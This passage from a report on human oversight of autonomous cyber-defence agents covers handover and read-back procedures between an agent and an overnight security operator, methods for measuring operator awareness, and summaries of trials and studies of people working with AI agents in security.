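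The hospitals had no comparison group, so something else that changed over the same period could explain part of the improvement. This is less likely because doctors included more of the important information in their handovers, which is how the programme was supposed to work, and the rate of harm that better handovers couldn't prevent barely changed. The physicians who classified each incident didn't know whether it came from before or after the programme, although the nurses who collected the reports did.

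Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At one they fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while at another they rose from 22.1 to 26.0, which could have been chance. Every hospital introduced the whole programme at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from reading information back and how much from the training.

Later research gives stronger evidence that handover programmes improve communication than that they improve outcomes for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handovers. Eight of nine elements had improved 18 months after the programme began, but readmission and complication rates had not changed significantly. *Physician inpatient handoffs* (2024), a systematic review, found mixed results and few randomised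 trials. None of the four studies that examined deaths found a significant improvement.

AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-Analyses of the Effects of Standardized Handoff Protocols* (2017), a summary of an earlier meta-analysis, is more positive about patient outcomes. It adds that structured handovers can take longer and that people still leave things out. A fixed format can remind the agent to list unknowns, but the agent can list only those it has recognised.

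None of this research took place in a SOC, and all of it involved handovers between people. The procedure below applies it by analogy.

### Early warning and a holding state

The agent can hand over only part of an engagement. It can pass the file server and payroll to the operator and keep looking after the laptops, accounts and blocked domain, which it can handle within its scope. The operator then has less to understand before acting.

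The first step is to warn the operator that they may have to take over. If the agent had called at 02:33, when it disabled the account with access to payroll, the operator could have been at a screen by 02:48. Because it called at 02:50, the operator was ready at 03:05, only 15 minutes before the payroll deadline.

Preparation can begin even earlier. At mission control, people on call received a daily 15-minute update so that they could take over quickly if needed. A firm could brief its night analyst each evening on systems under repair, travelling staff and deadlines such as the wage run.

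Between the warning and the handover, the agent needs a holding state, a limited mode that keeps the situation from getting worse while a person prepares to take over. In this state, the agent should continue the work its scope allows but avoid anything that would change the decisions the operator has to make. Stopping completely would be simpler but would leave the network unwatched.

| Part of the engagement | What the agent does while the operator reads |
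|---|---|
| Two isolated laptops, two disabled accounts, one blocked domain | Keeps them as they are and checks that they stay that way |
| Third laptop | Isolates it if it reconnects |
| File server | Watches its traffic through the network switch but sends it no commands |
| Payroll server | Leaves it online and watches its traffic |
| Logs | Continues copying new entries to the separate log system |
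| Another account that the intruder takes over | Disables it and adds one line to the handover message |

The agent should freeze the text of the handover message once the operator opens it and show anything new separately. Otherwise a sentence could change after the operator has read it.

A holding state may also include a temporary restriction that the firm has approved in advance. For example, the agent could block the file server's connections to the internet for 30 minutes but let the server keep working inside the office. This would do little harm at 03:00 and would make it harder for the intruder to send files out, but the intruder might notice and start destroying files instead.

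Such a measure also gives the operator more time to respond. In the earlier payroll calculation, asking the operator was worthwhile only if the wait was under 35 minutes. A temporary restriction on payroll that halved the damage per minute would double that limit to 70 minutes, provided the damage accumulated at a steady rate.

The holding state needs a time limit too. If the operator hasn't accepted the handover after a few minutes, the agent should call the next person on the list. It shouldn't treat silence as acceptance, or as permission to act on the servers itself.

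### The handover message

By 03:05 the operator has signed in. The message follows the I-PASS order, starting with how serious the situation is and ending with questions for the receiver.

> Please take over the file server and the payroll server, which the agent is not allowed to disconnect. This is urgent because the intruder is probably still using the file server. The agent detected a stolen password in use at 02:10. At 02:41 it sent the file server a command to end the intruder's sessions. The server has not replied since, but it was exchanging traffic with the intruder's address at 03:04. One stolen account had access to payroll, but it is not known whether the intruder used it there. The agent recommends disconnecting the file server, so please decide now whether to do that. Then read payroll's sign-in log, which the agent cannot open, and decide by 03:20 whether to take payroll offline.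 Payroll stays online if you do not answer. If you take it offline, its restart must begin by 05:50. The agent will phone you if payroll contacts the intruder's address. If the file server recovers, the 02:41 command may still run. The agent will keep handling the laptops, accounts and domain, but it will send no new commands to either server. Before you accept, please say which server is more urgent, what is not known about payroll, and what you will do first.

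This takes about a minute to read. It leaves out the times of the successful actions, which the operator can find in the catch-up view. But it includes the old command to the file server, because a command that runs late could surprise someone trying to preserve evidence there.

The message also includes the agent's recommendation, much as the NASA controllers gave their opinions. A recommendation could encourage automation bias, so the agent should also provide the switch record behind it.

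### Read-back and transfer of authority

Suppose the operator replies, "Payroll is more urgent because the intruder is in there, so I'll shut it down first." In the message, this was only a possibility, but the operator has taken it as fact and is about to stop the wage run while the intruder probably continues to read documents on the file server. A box marked "I have read this message" would not have exposed the mistake.

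The agent should ask what evidence the operator has that the intruder is on payroll. It shouldn't simply correct the answer, since the operator may have already opened the sign-in log and know more than the agent does. If the operator has no evidence, the agent can point to the sentence about what is unknown and to the traffic from the file server.

A language model can compare the operator's reply with the account, but it may miss a misunderstanding or reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The read-back should therefore inform the operator without letting the agent refuse the handover. An operator who sees files disappearing must be able to take control at once and answer the questions later. Short questions about specific facts should work better than a request to summarise the message, because a tired person can paraphrase a text without taking it in.

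After the read-back, the operator accepts the two servers by name. The program that carries out the agent's commands records who accepted what and when, and from then on rejects any new command from the agent to either server. Without this handover, the agent might try again to end sessions on the file server while the operator is copying evidence from it, or the operator and the agent might each leave payroll to the other.

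The display should show who has authority over each system, because colleagues may join later. An engineer who signs in at 03:15 to help can read "File server: night analyst, since 03:08" and know whom to ask before touching the server.

The agent should then keep assisting for a while, as the departing controller does at mission control. It can run searches for the operator, check whether a disconnection worked, record what the operator does and give a reminder before 05:50 if payroll is offline. It should also watch for evidence against what the operator said in the read-back, and interrupt the operator for that but not for minor suggestions. For example, if the operator accepted that the intruder was active only on the file server, traffic between payroll and the intruder's address would justify an interruption.

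An operator who takes control without warning skips most of these steps, so the agent has to complete them afterwards. It should stop starting new actions immediately, list any commands that are still running, and offer the handover message once the operator has dealt with the emergency. The control panel needs separate buttons for the holding state and a complete stop, because otherwise an operator who only wants to prevent the next action could switch off the monitoring as well.

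### Returning work to the agent

Handing control back can take time, even though the agent is always ready. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, half of the drivers' returns to automation took longer than about 4.3 seconds, and the slowest took almost 24. Eriksson's thesis suggests that drivers may wait until they believe the automation can cope with the situation. A cyber defence operator has good reason to wait too, and to decide first what the agent failed to handle.

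Suppose the operator switches off the file server's network connection at 03:12. Payroll's sign-in log has no session from either stolen account, so the operator leaves payroll online. By 03:30 the operator wants to sleep and returns payroll to the agent.

The agent hasn't seen the sign-in log and may not know who disconnected the file server. If the operator tells it only to "keep an eye on payroll", it will have to guess whether that includes ending a suspicious session. A better instruction gives the new facts along with the new limits:

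> I disconnected the file server at 03:12 to preserve evidence. Do not reconnect it or send it commands. Payroll's log shows no sign-in from the stolen accounts. You may read that log until 07:30, and may end any payroll session opened by an account you have already disabled. Do not take payroll offline. Phone me if any other account opens the wage files before 06:30, or if you lose access to the log.

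The permission to read the log removes one reason for the original handover. The operator must have the authority to grant this permission. The program that carries out commands should enforce it along with the other limits, because a model can misread an instruction or lose track of it during a long task.

The agent now gives the read-back. It should list what it will do in likely cases, because repeating the operator's words would prove little. For example, it might say that it will phone the operator and leave the session open if a payroll clerk signs in at 05:00 and opens the wage files. The operator may realise that the clerk starts at 05:00 every payday, and can add an exception before going to bed.

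The operator should also wait until the agent has opened the log, so that if the new permission doesn't work, they find out at 03:32 rather than when somebody opens the wage files.

When the limits expire, the agent should return to the holding state and ask for new instructions. It shouldn't go back to its original permissions, since the operator narrowed them for a reason.

### The change of shift

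At 07:00 the night analyst hands over to a colleague on the day shift. The agent has been running throughout and can prepare most of the written update, but it may have no record of why the night analyst left payroll online, or which of its conclusions the analyst doubted. The day analyst should read the running account first and then speak to the night analyst, by phone if necessary. This follows the practice at mission control, where staff looked through recent log entries first and used the conversation to ask questions. Patterson and colleagues recommended automatic logs to supplement that conversation, not replace it, because the logs of the time didn't highlight urgent priorities or unexpected events, though an agent can now do some of this.

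Unfinished work deserves the most attention. The third laptop is still missing, somebody has to examine the file server before reconnecting it, and two employees need new passwords. By the end of the call, each task should have a named person responsible for it, including the tasks the agent is doing, because someone has to notice if the agent fails. Patterson and colleagues list dropped tasks and unjustified changes to earlier decisions among the known consequences of a poor handover. A day analyst who sees only that the file server is offline might reconnect it so colleagues can get their documents, which could destroy evidence or let the intruder back in.

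The timing of the handover also matters. The Toronto ambulance centre changed its dispatchers' shifts ten minutes before the ambulance crews' shifts, so that the two handovers wouldn't coincide. Similarly, the agent's temporary limits last until 07:30, because if they expired at 07:00, the agent would request new instructions during the call. If the missing laptop reconnects during the call, the night analyst should keep responsibility until the agent has confirmed that the laptop is isolated.

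The day analyst then accepts the engagement by name. The night analyst also tells the agent about the change so that it doesn't phone them while they're asleep.

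## Trials with cyber defenders

Much of the advice so far on accounts, updates and handovers comes from studies of pilots, drivers, doctors and students at simulated controls. Only a handful of trials have put people and automated agents together in cyber defence or something close to it. How useful they are to a firm depends on what they measured, and an operator's awareness is hard to measure.

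### Three ways to measure awareness

In Endsley's own method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask participants about the situation, for example how high an aircraft is or where it will be in a minute. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. Participants can't look anything up, so SAGAT tests only what they had in mind. An operator who has forgotten the name of a disabled account gets no credit, even if they could have found it in two seconds. Researchers also need to pause the task, so they can't use SAGAT during a live intrusion.

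The psychologist Francis Durso and colleagues developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which questions operators while the task continues and the screens stay on. A researcher signals that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have a moment, then answers. The delay before accepting shows how busy the operator is, and the delay before answering shows how easily they can recall or find the fact. This suits security work, where knowing which record to open is part of the skill. But every question adds to the workload, and some tell the operator what to check. For example, an operator who hears "Has the file server replied yet?" will check the file server.

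The cheapest method is to ask people how aware they felt. In the short version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they give three ratings from 1 to 7 after the task: the demand the situation placed on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S), and their understanding (U). The score is:

SART = U − (D − S)

SART can be used anywhere, including in a real SOC, but people rating themselves can't allow for things they don't know they missed. Suppose two operators each read one of the two messages about the overnight case. The first reads the activity message, with its count of five successes, and rates demand at 3, supply at 5 and understanding at 6, for a score of 8. The second reads the orienting message and learns about the silent file server and the gap in its log. This operator knows far more about the night but rates demand at 6, supply at 5 and understanding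 at 4, for a score of only 3.

Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because a confident operator will probably check less, but they can't replace a test with right and wrong answers. In the US Navy experiments on interruptions, people kept using a replay tool that did not improve their performance, which suggests they felt it was helping.

### Six questions about the overnight case

SAGAT and SPAM both need somebody who knows the right answers, and in a real intrusion nobody may know them for weeks. A firm can get around this by re-creating the night as a drill, with a colleague playing the intruder. It could freeze the screen at 03:07, when the operator has read the handover message but has not yet accepted the two servers, then ask the operator six questions and how sure they are of each answer.

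| Subject | Question | Correct answer | Operator's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Which machine is the intruder probably still using? | The file server | The file server | 95% |
| Intruder | Has the intruder used the payroll server? | Not known | Yes | 90% |
| Network | How many people can't sign in because of the agent? | Two | Two | 80% |
| Network | If payroll goes offline, when must its restart begin? | By 05:50 | By 05:50 | 70% |
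| Agent | Which of its commands might still take effect? | The 02:41 command to the file server | None | 85% |
| Agent | What will it do if the third laptop reconnects? | Isolate it | Wait for approval | 90% |

The operator answers three of the six questions correctly, with an average confidence of 85%. The breakdown by topic is more useful than the total. The operator gets both questions about the network right, one of the two about the intruder and neither of the two about the agent, so this operator most needs to find out what the agent is still doing.

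The colleague playing the intruder in the drill may never have touched payroll, so answering "no" to the payroll question would match the facts. The firm should still mark that answer wrong, because nothing the operator had seen by 03:07 supported it. Unless the firm marks every answer against the evidence available at the time, it will reward lucky guesses. It should also pool the results of several drills, since a single answer changes a six-question score by 17 percentage points.

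### The NATO exercise

The trial closest to real network defence took place in November 2022 at Cyber Coalition, NATO's annual cyber defence exercise. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States supplied a prototype of the kind of agent that Kott and colleagues had planned. The prototype collected data, mapped how attacks, traffic and machines were related, and advised its users on what to do next.

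In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023) gave a prototype autonomous defence agent to three of six teams, chosen at random. The teams, working remotely from several countries, had to set up computer services and keep the power on at an imaginary military base while also attacking one another. None had seen the scenario or the networks before. If a team's power went off for more than ten minutes, critical systems could fail. The researchers evaluated the agent using the teams' own reports and the total time that systems stayed up.

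According to Argonne National Laboratory, all six teams kept their grids online, so that outcome doesn't show whether the agent helped. The sample is also so small that the three teams with the agent would take the top three places one time in 20 even if the agent made no difference.

The exercise showed that teams could use such an agent while under attack on an unfamiliar network. Benjamin Blakely, who led the experiment with the AICA prototype, also valued being able to "see the network as AICA sees it". Blakely and colleagues concluded that the prototype's automated responses and its interactions with operators both needed further development.

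### Teams that did better and felt worse

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency response experiment with more teams and a clearer result. Sixty people recruited online played a game in which teams of three sent police, fire and hazardous materials crews to incidents around a city. A collision involving a tanker, for example, needed a police car, a fire engine and a chemical truck. There were ten teams of each of four types: three people, two people and an AI agent, one person and two agents, and three agents. The agents had learned the game through 200,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. Human players could send each other messages, but the agents could neither send nor read them.

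Teams made up entirely of agents scored highest. The two kinds of mixed team scored about equally, and both beat the all-human teams.

McNeese and colleagues also measured team situation awareness, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the all-human teams again scored lowest. The computer calculated this score from the game's records, giving points for sending the right crews in the right order and for having them arrive close together, so it measures coordination. The all-agent teams scored as well as the mixed teams, although they had no human members. A player in a mixed team could have earned a high score without knowing what the agents were doing.

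Players then completed a survey about how well teammates shared knowledge, trusted each other and worked together. All-human teams averaged 74.8 out of 100. Teams with one agent averaged 43.8 and teams with two averaged 43.0, both about 42% lower than all-human teams. Some of that gap comes from the questions. For example, players had to rate the statement "My teammates consistently demonstrate effective listening skills", and an agent that can't read messages was bound to score poorly on it.

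Even so, performance and the feeling of working together clearly moved in opposite directions when agents joined. A firm that judges its defence agent by whether analysts feel they work well with it could reject a good agent, or keep a bad one that writes friendly messages.

### Military users in Britain

The British defence ministry's research agency, Dstl, funded a much larger programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), which ended in March 2025. The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, the engineering firm that led the work on concepts, describes more than 100 contracts worth over £20 million. Most of the projects were about the agents themselves. One team installed trained agents on a replica of a Royal Navy ship's control system. Another built a "cyber first aid" agent for a drone. It takes or recommends containment actions that a non-expert can understand, to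 allow time for a proper repair.

A company called Tulpa interviewed more than ten military stakeholders, then built a console for managing agents at different levels of autonomy in simulated scenarios. Users could set an agent's policy at the start, watch its performance and correct its behaviour while it ran, and afterwards review what it had done. No other trial described here attempted to cover an engagement from start to finish.

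Few results have been published. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) confirms that military users evaluated the prototypes to explore how different autonomy modes can build trust and encourage adoption, but it does not give the number of participants or any findings. QinetiQ, which evaluated the programme's agents, lists teamwork between agents and human operators among the areas that still need work before deployment in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025).

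### A hacking competition

The most detailed record of how people work with an agent on security problems comes from attack rather than defence. In a capture-the-flag competition, players break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they have solved the challenge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour event that the researchers ran at a university, with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. They could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, and 38 of them exchanged 2,299 messages with it.

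Before the competition, 80% of participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, and many planned to refine its ideas or reject some of them. During the competition, the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

Most players had also said they would want to understand a command before running it. In practice, they typically ran the assistant's command and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. The challenge author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought these players had become little more than an interface between the AI and the computer. Even expert players did this. An operator who approves a defence agent's requests that quickly provides only nominal oversight.

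Tang and colleagues also gave the same challenges to four autonomous agents, each tested with three language models. The best of the 12 combinations solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing. Two others would have come third and fifth.

The human teams had access to the same models, and Tang and colleagues find that poor instructions from players were often the bottleneck. But the software around the model also mattered. Another agent used the same model as the second-placed one but solved only three challenges, partly because its fixed set of tools couldn't cope with anything unexpected. The players' assistant was not designed to solve challenges by itself.

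After the competition, the developers of the best agent returned to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional help. In one, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a computer without one. A person told it to stop and study the program's code, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested looking at more of the code. With this kind of help, the agent solved two more challenges, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place.

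This is encouraging evidence for sparse supervision, but not a fair test. The helpers had built the agent and already knew which challenges it would fail. The study also had no comparison in which the agent got more time and money instead of help. Capturing a flag also gives a clear signal of success, which, as Chismon noted, defenders often lack. An operator watching the overnight agent would have to work out for themselves that it was stuck.

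### A game on an attack graph

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, tested whether a machine's predictions help people defend a network. Eighty online workers with jobs in software or IT played a 40-round game on a network of six machines holding different amounts of data. In each round, the player chose one machine to protect while a program chose one to attack. The attacker succeeded only if the two choices differed. Half of the players saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw the probabilities of different attack routes, which a model calculated from the attacker's behaviour.

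Players with the predictions protected 85.9% of the data on average, and those without them protected 85.3%. The difference could easily be chance.

The scoring made differences between the groups hard to detect. An attacker could take at most one machine per round, so even a careless defender kept most of the data. If all six machines had held the same amount, a player who chose at random would have saved 86.1% of the data on average, and one who guessed wrong every time would have saved 83.3%. The attacker also acted mostly at random in the early rounds, when there was little to predict. With 40 players in each group, the study could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

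Players who saw the predictions finished in a median of 255 seconds, compared with 342 for those who didn't. Aref and colleagues point out that the predictions may have helped players think efficiently, or may have let them avoid thinking. Showing some players wrong predictions would have helped distinguish these explanations, because people who follow predictions without question will do worse when the predictions are wrong. Players also chose which version of the game to join, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

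Players in both groups often protected the same machine again after a successful defence, but tended to avoid it after a failure. They returned to it only about one time in ten, less often than if they had chosen at random. The automated defenders in the study showed no such pattern. An intruder who noticed the players' habit could exploit it by attacking the same machine twice in a row.

### How analysts use language models at work

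The trials put people in artificial situations for a day at most. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) instead examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts could use the model however they liked.

| Purpose | Share of queries |
|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 22% |
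| Understanding or writing code and search patterns | 11% |

Most conversations were short, and three-quarters of those with more than one query had only two or three. Analysts typically asked what an unfamiliar command does. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make decisions themselves.

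That may be true, but the analysts also had little reason to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it would often have had to assess a command without information about where it ran. In the university SOC described earlier, where an agent investigated the alert and offered a verdict unprompted, analysts kept that verdict on two-thirds of tickets. Perhaps analysts don't ask a machine to decide when it has less information than they do, but let it decide more often when it has done the investigation, as a defence agent has. The query study can't settle this because it didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved. Usage was also very uneven, and one analyst sent about 600 of the queries.

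### What practitioners fear

People who work in SOCs worry about this drift. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and attack testers from 17 organisations. One security chief summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers asked each interviewee to rate five risks of using language models: invented information, bias, declining accuracy over time, leaks of private data, and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

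Participants mostly blamed over-reliance on people, not the technology. They named seven causes: inexperience, constant use, a gradual shift to accepting output uncritically, time pressure, exhaustion, explanations that sound convincing even when they are wrong, and a weaker sense of responsibility when the decision is shared with a machine. One manager predicted that analysts would skip a review once because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions without anyone having noticed. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output.

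Their proposed remedies partly conflict. Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to a person. But false alarms wear analysts out, and participants had named exhaustion as a cause of over-reliance. Some also observed that only an expert can reliably spot a model's mistakes, although many thought the tools were most useful to junior staff.

The interviews record participants' expectations, which may differ from what happens. The researchers had put over-reliance on the list, although participants had raised similar concerns before seeing it. Most participants worked in western Europe, and all had chosen to take part in a study about language models.

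### What a person adds when the agent scores higher

If an agent alone outperforms most people, and a team of agents outperforms a team of humans and agents, a firm may wonder why it should involve the operator at all.

One reason is that the operator knows things the agent doesn't. A manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft. Large encrypted transfers at night look like theft, but everyone in the SOC knew these were backups. The emergency game and the hacking competition required little of this knowledge because their designers had built in nearly everything a player needed. Those scores therefore leave out much of what an experienced employee contributes. The agent could be given some of this knowledge, such as the backup schedule, but nobody can write down in advance every fact that might matter.

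The other reason is accountability. One security chief told the interviewers that if ransomware locked a customer's files because of a model's mistake, the customer wouldn't care about the technology and would want somebody to answer for it. This is a good argument for having a responsible person, but a weaker one for having that person approve each action, because someone who approves a command within seconds and without understanding it can take the blame but hasn't improved the decision.

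The opposing view is that people cause delay and add their own errors. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting wrongly, saying, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". Another thought automated responses were too dangerous, though both analysts could be right about different actions.

The errors that people add become more important as agents improve. Suppose an agent is right in a share *a* of its decisions. The operator corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but also wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct decisions. Together they are right in this share of cases:

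a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Take an operator who catches half of the agent's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its good decisions.

| Agent alone | Agent with this operator | Most good decisions the operator can overrule before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 92.8% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 94.6% | 0.5% |

The same operator clearly helps the weakest agent but hinders the two strongest. Real results seem to follow this pattern to some extent. Aref and colleagues cite a large review in which combinations of people and AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, mainly in decision-making tasks.

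The table counts every mistake equally, but a firm should give more weight to the expensive ones. An operator who wrongly overrules two laptop isolations but prevents one needless payroll shutdown makes the agent less accurate but saves the firm a lot of money. Operators also don't have to review every decision. An operator who steps in only with information the agent lacks, such as a call from the payroll clerk, will seldom overrule a good decision. Similarly, the developers who helped the hacking agent left most of the work to it and stepped in where they could see that it was stuck. To do that, a person has to know what the agent has been doing.

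### Whether anyone tested what operators knew

None of the five trials reported a test of whether people understood what the agent had done. The NATO researchers collected the teams' own reports and system uptime. The emergency experiment included an awareness score, but it was based on truck movements, and the survey covered how well players felt their team worked. Frazer-Nash published no measurements from its military users. The competition recorded how quickly players obeyed the assistant, but not what they believed it was doing. Players of the attack-graph game had no agent working for them.

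A suitable trial wouldn't have to be large. Researchers could simulate the overnight case, give one group of analysts the activity message and another the orienting message, and freeze the screen before anyone decides about payroll. If scores on the six questions have a standard deviation of 1.2, about 23 analysts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one question. The total of 46 is a few more than took part in the competition study. In some runs the agent's account should contain a mistake, such as listing the file server's sessions as ended, so that researchers can also see which analysts notice.
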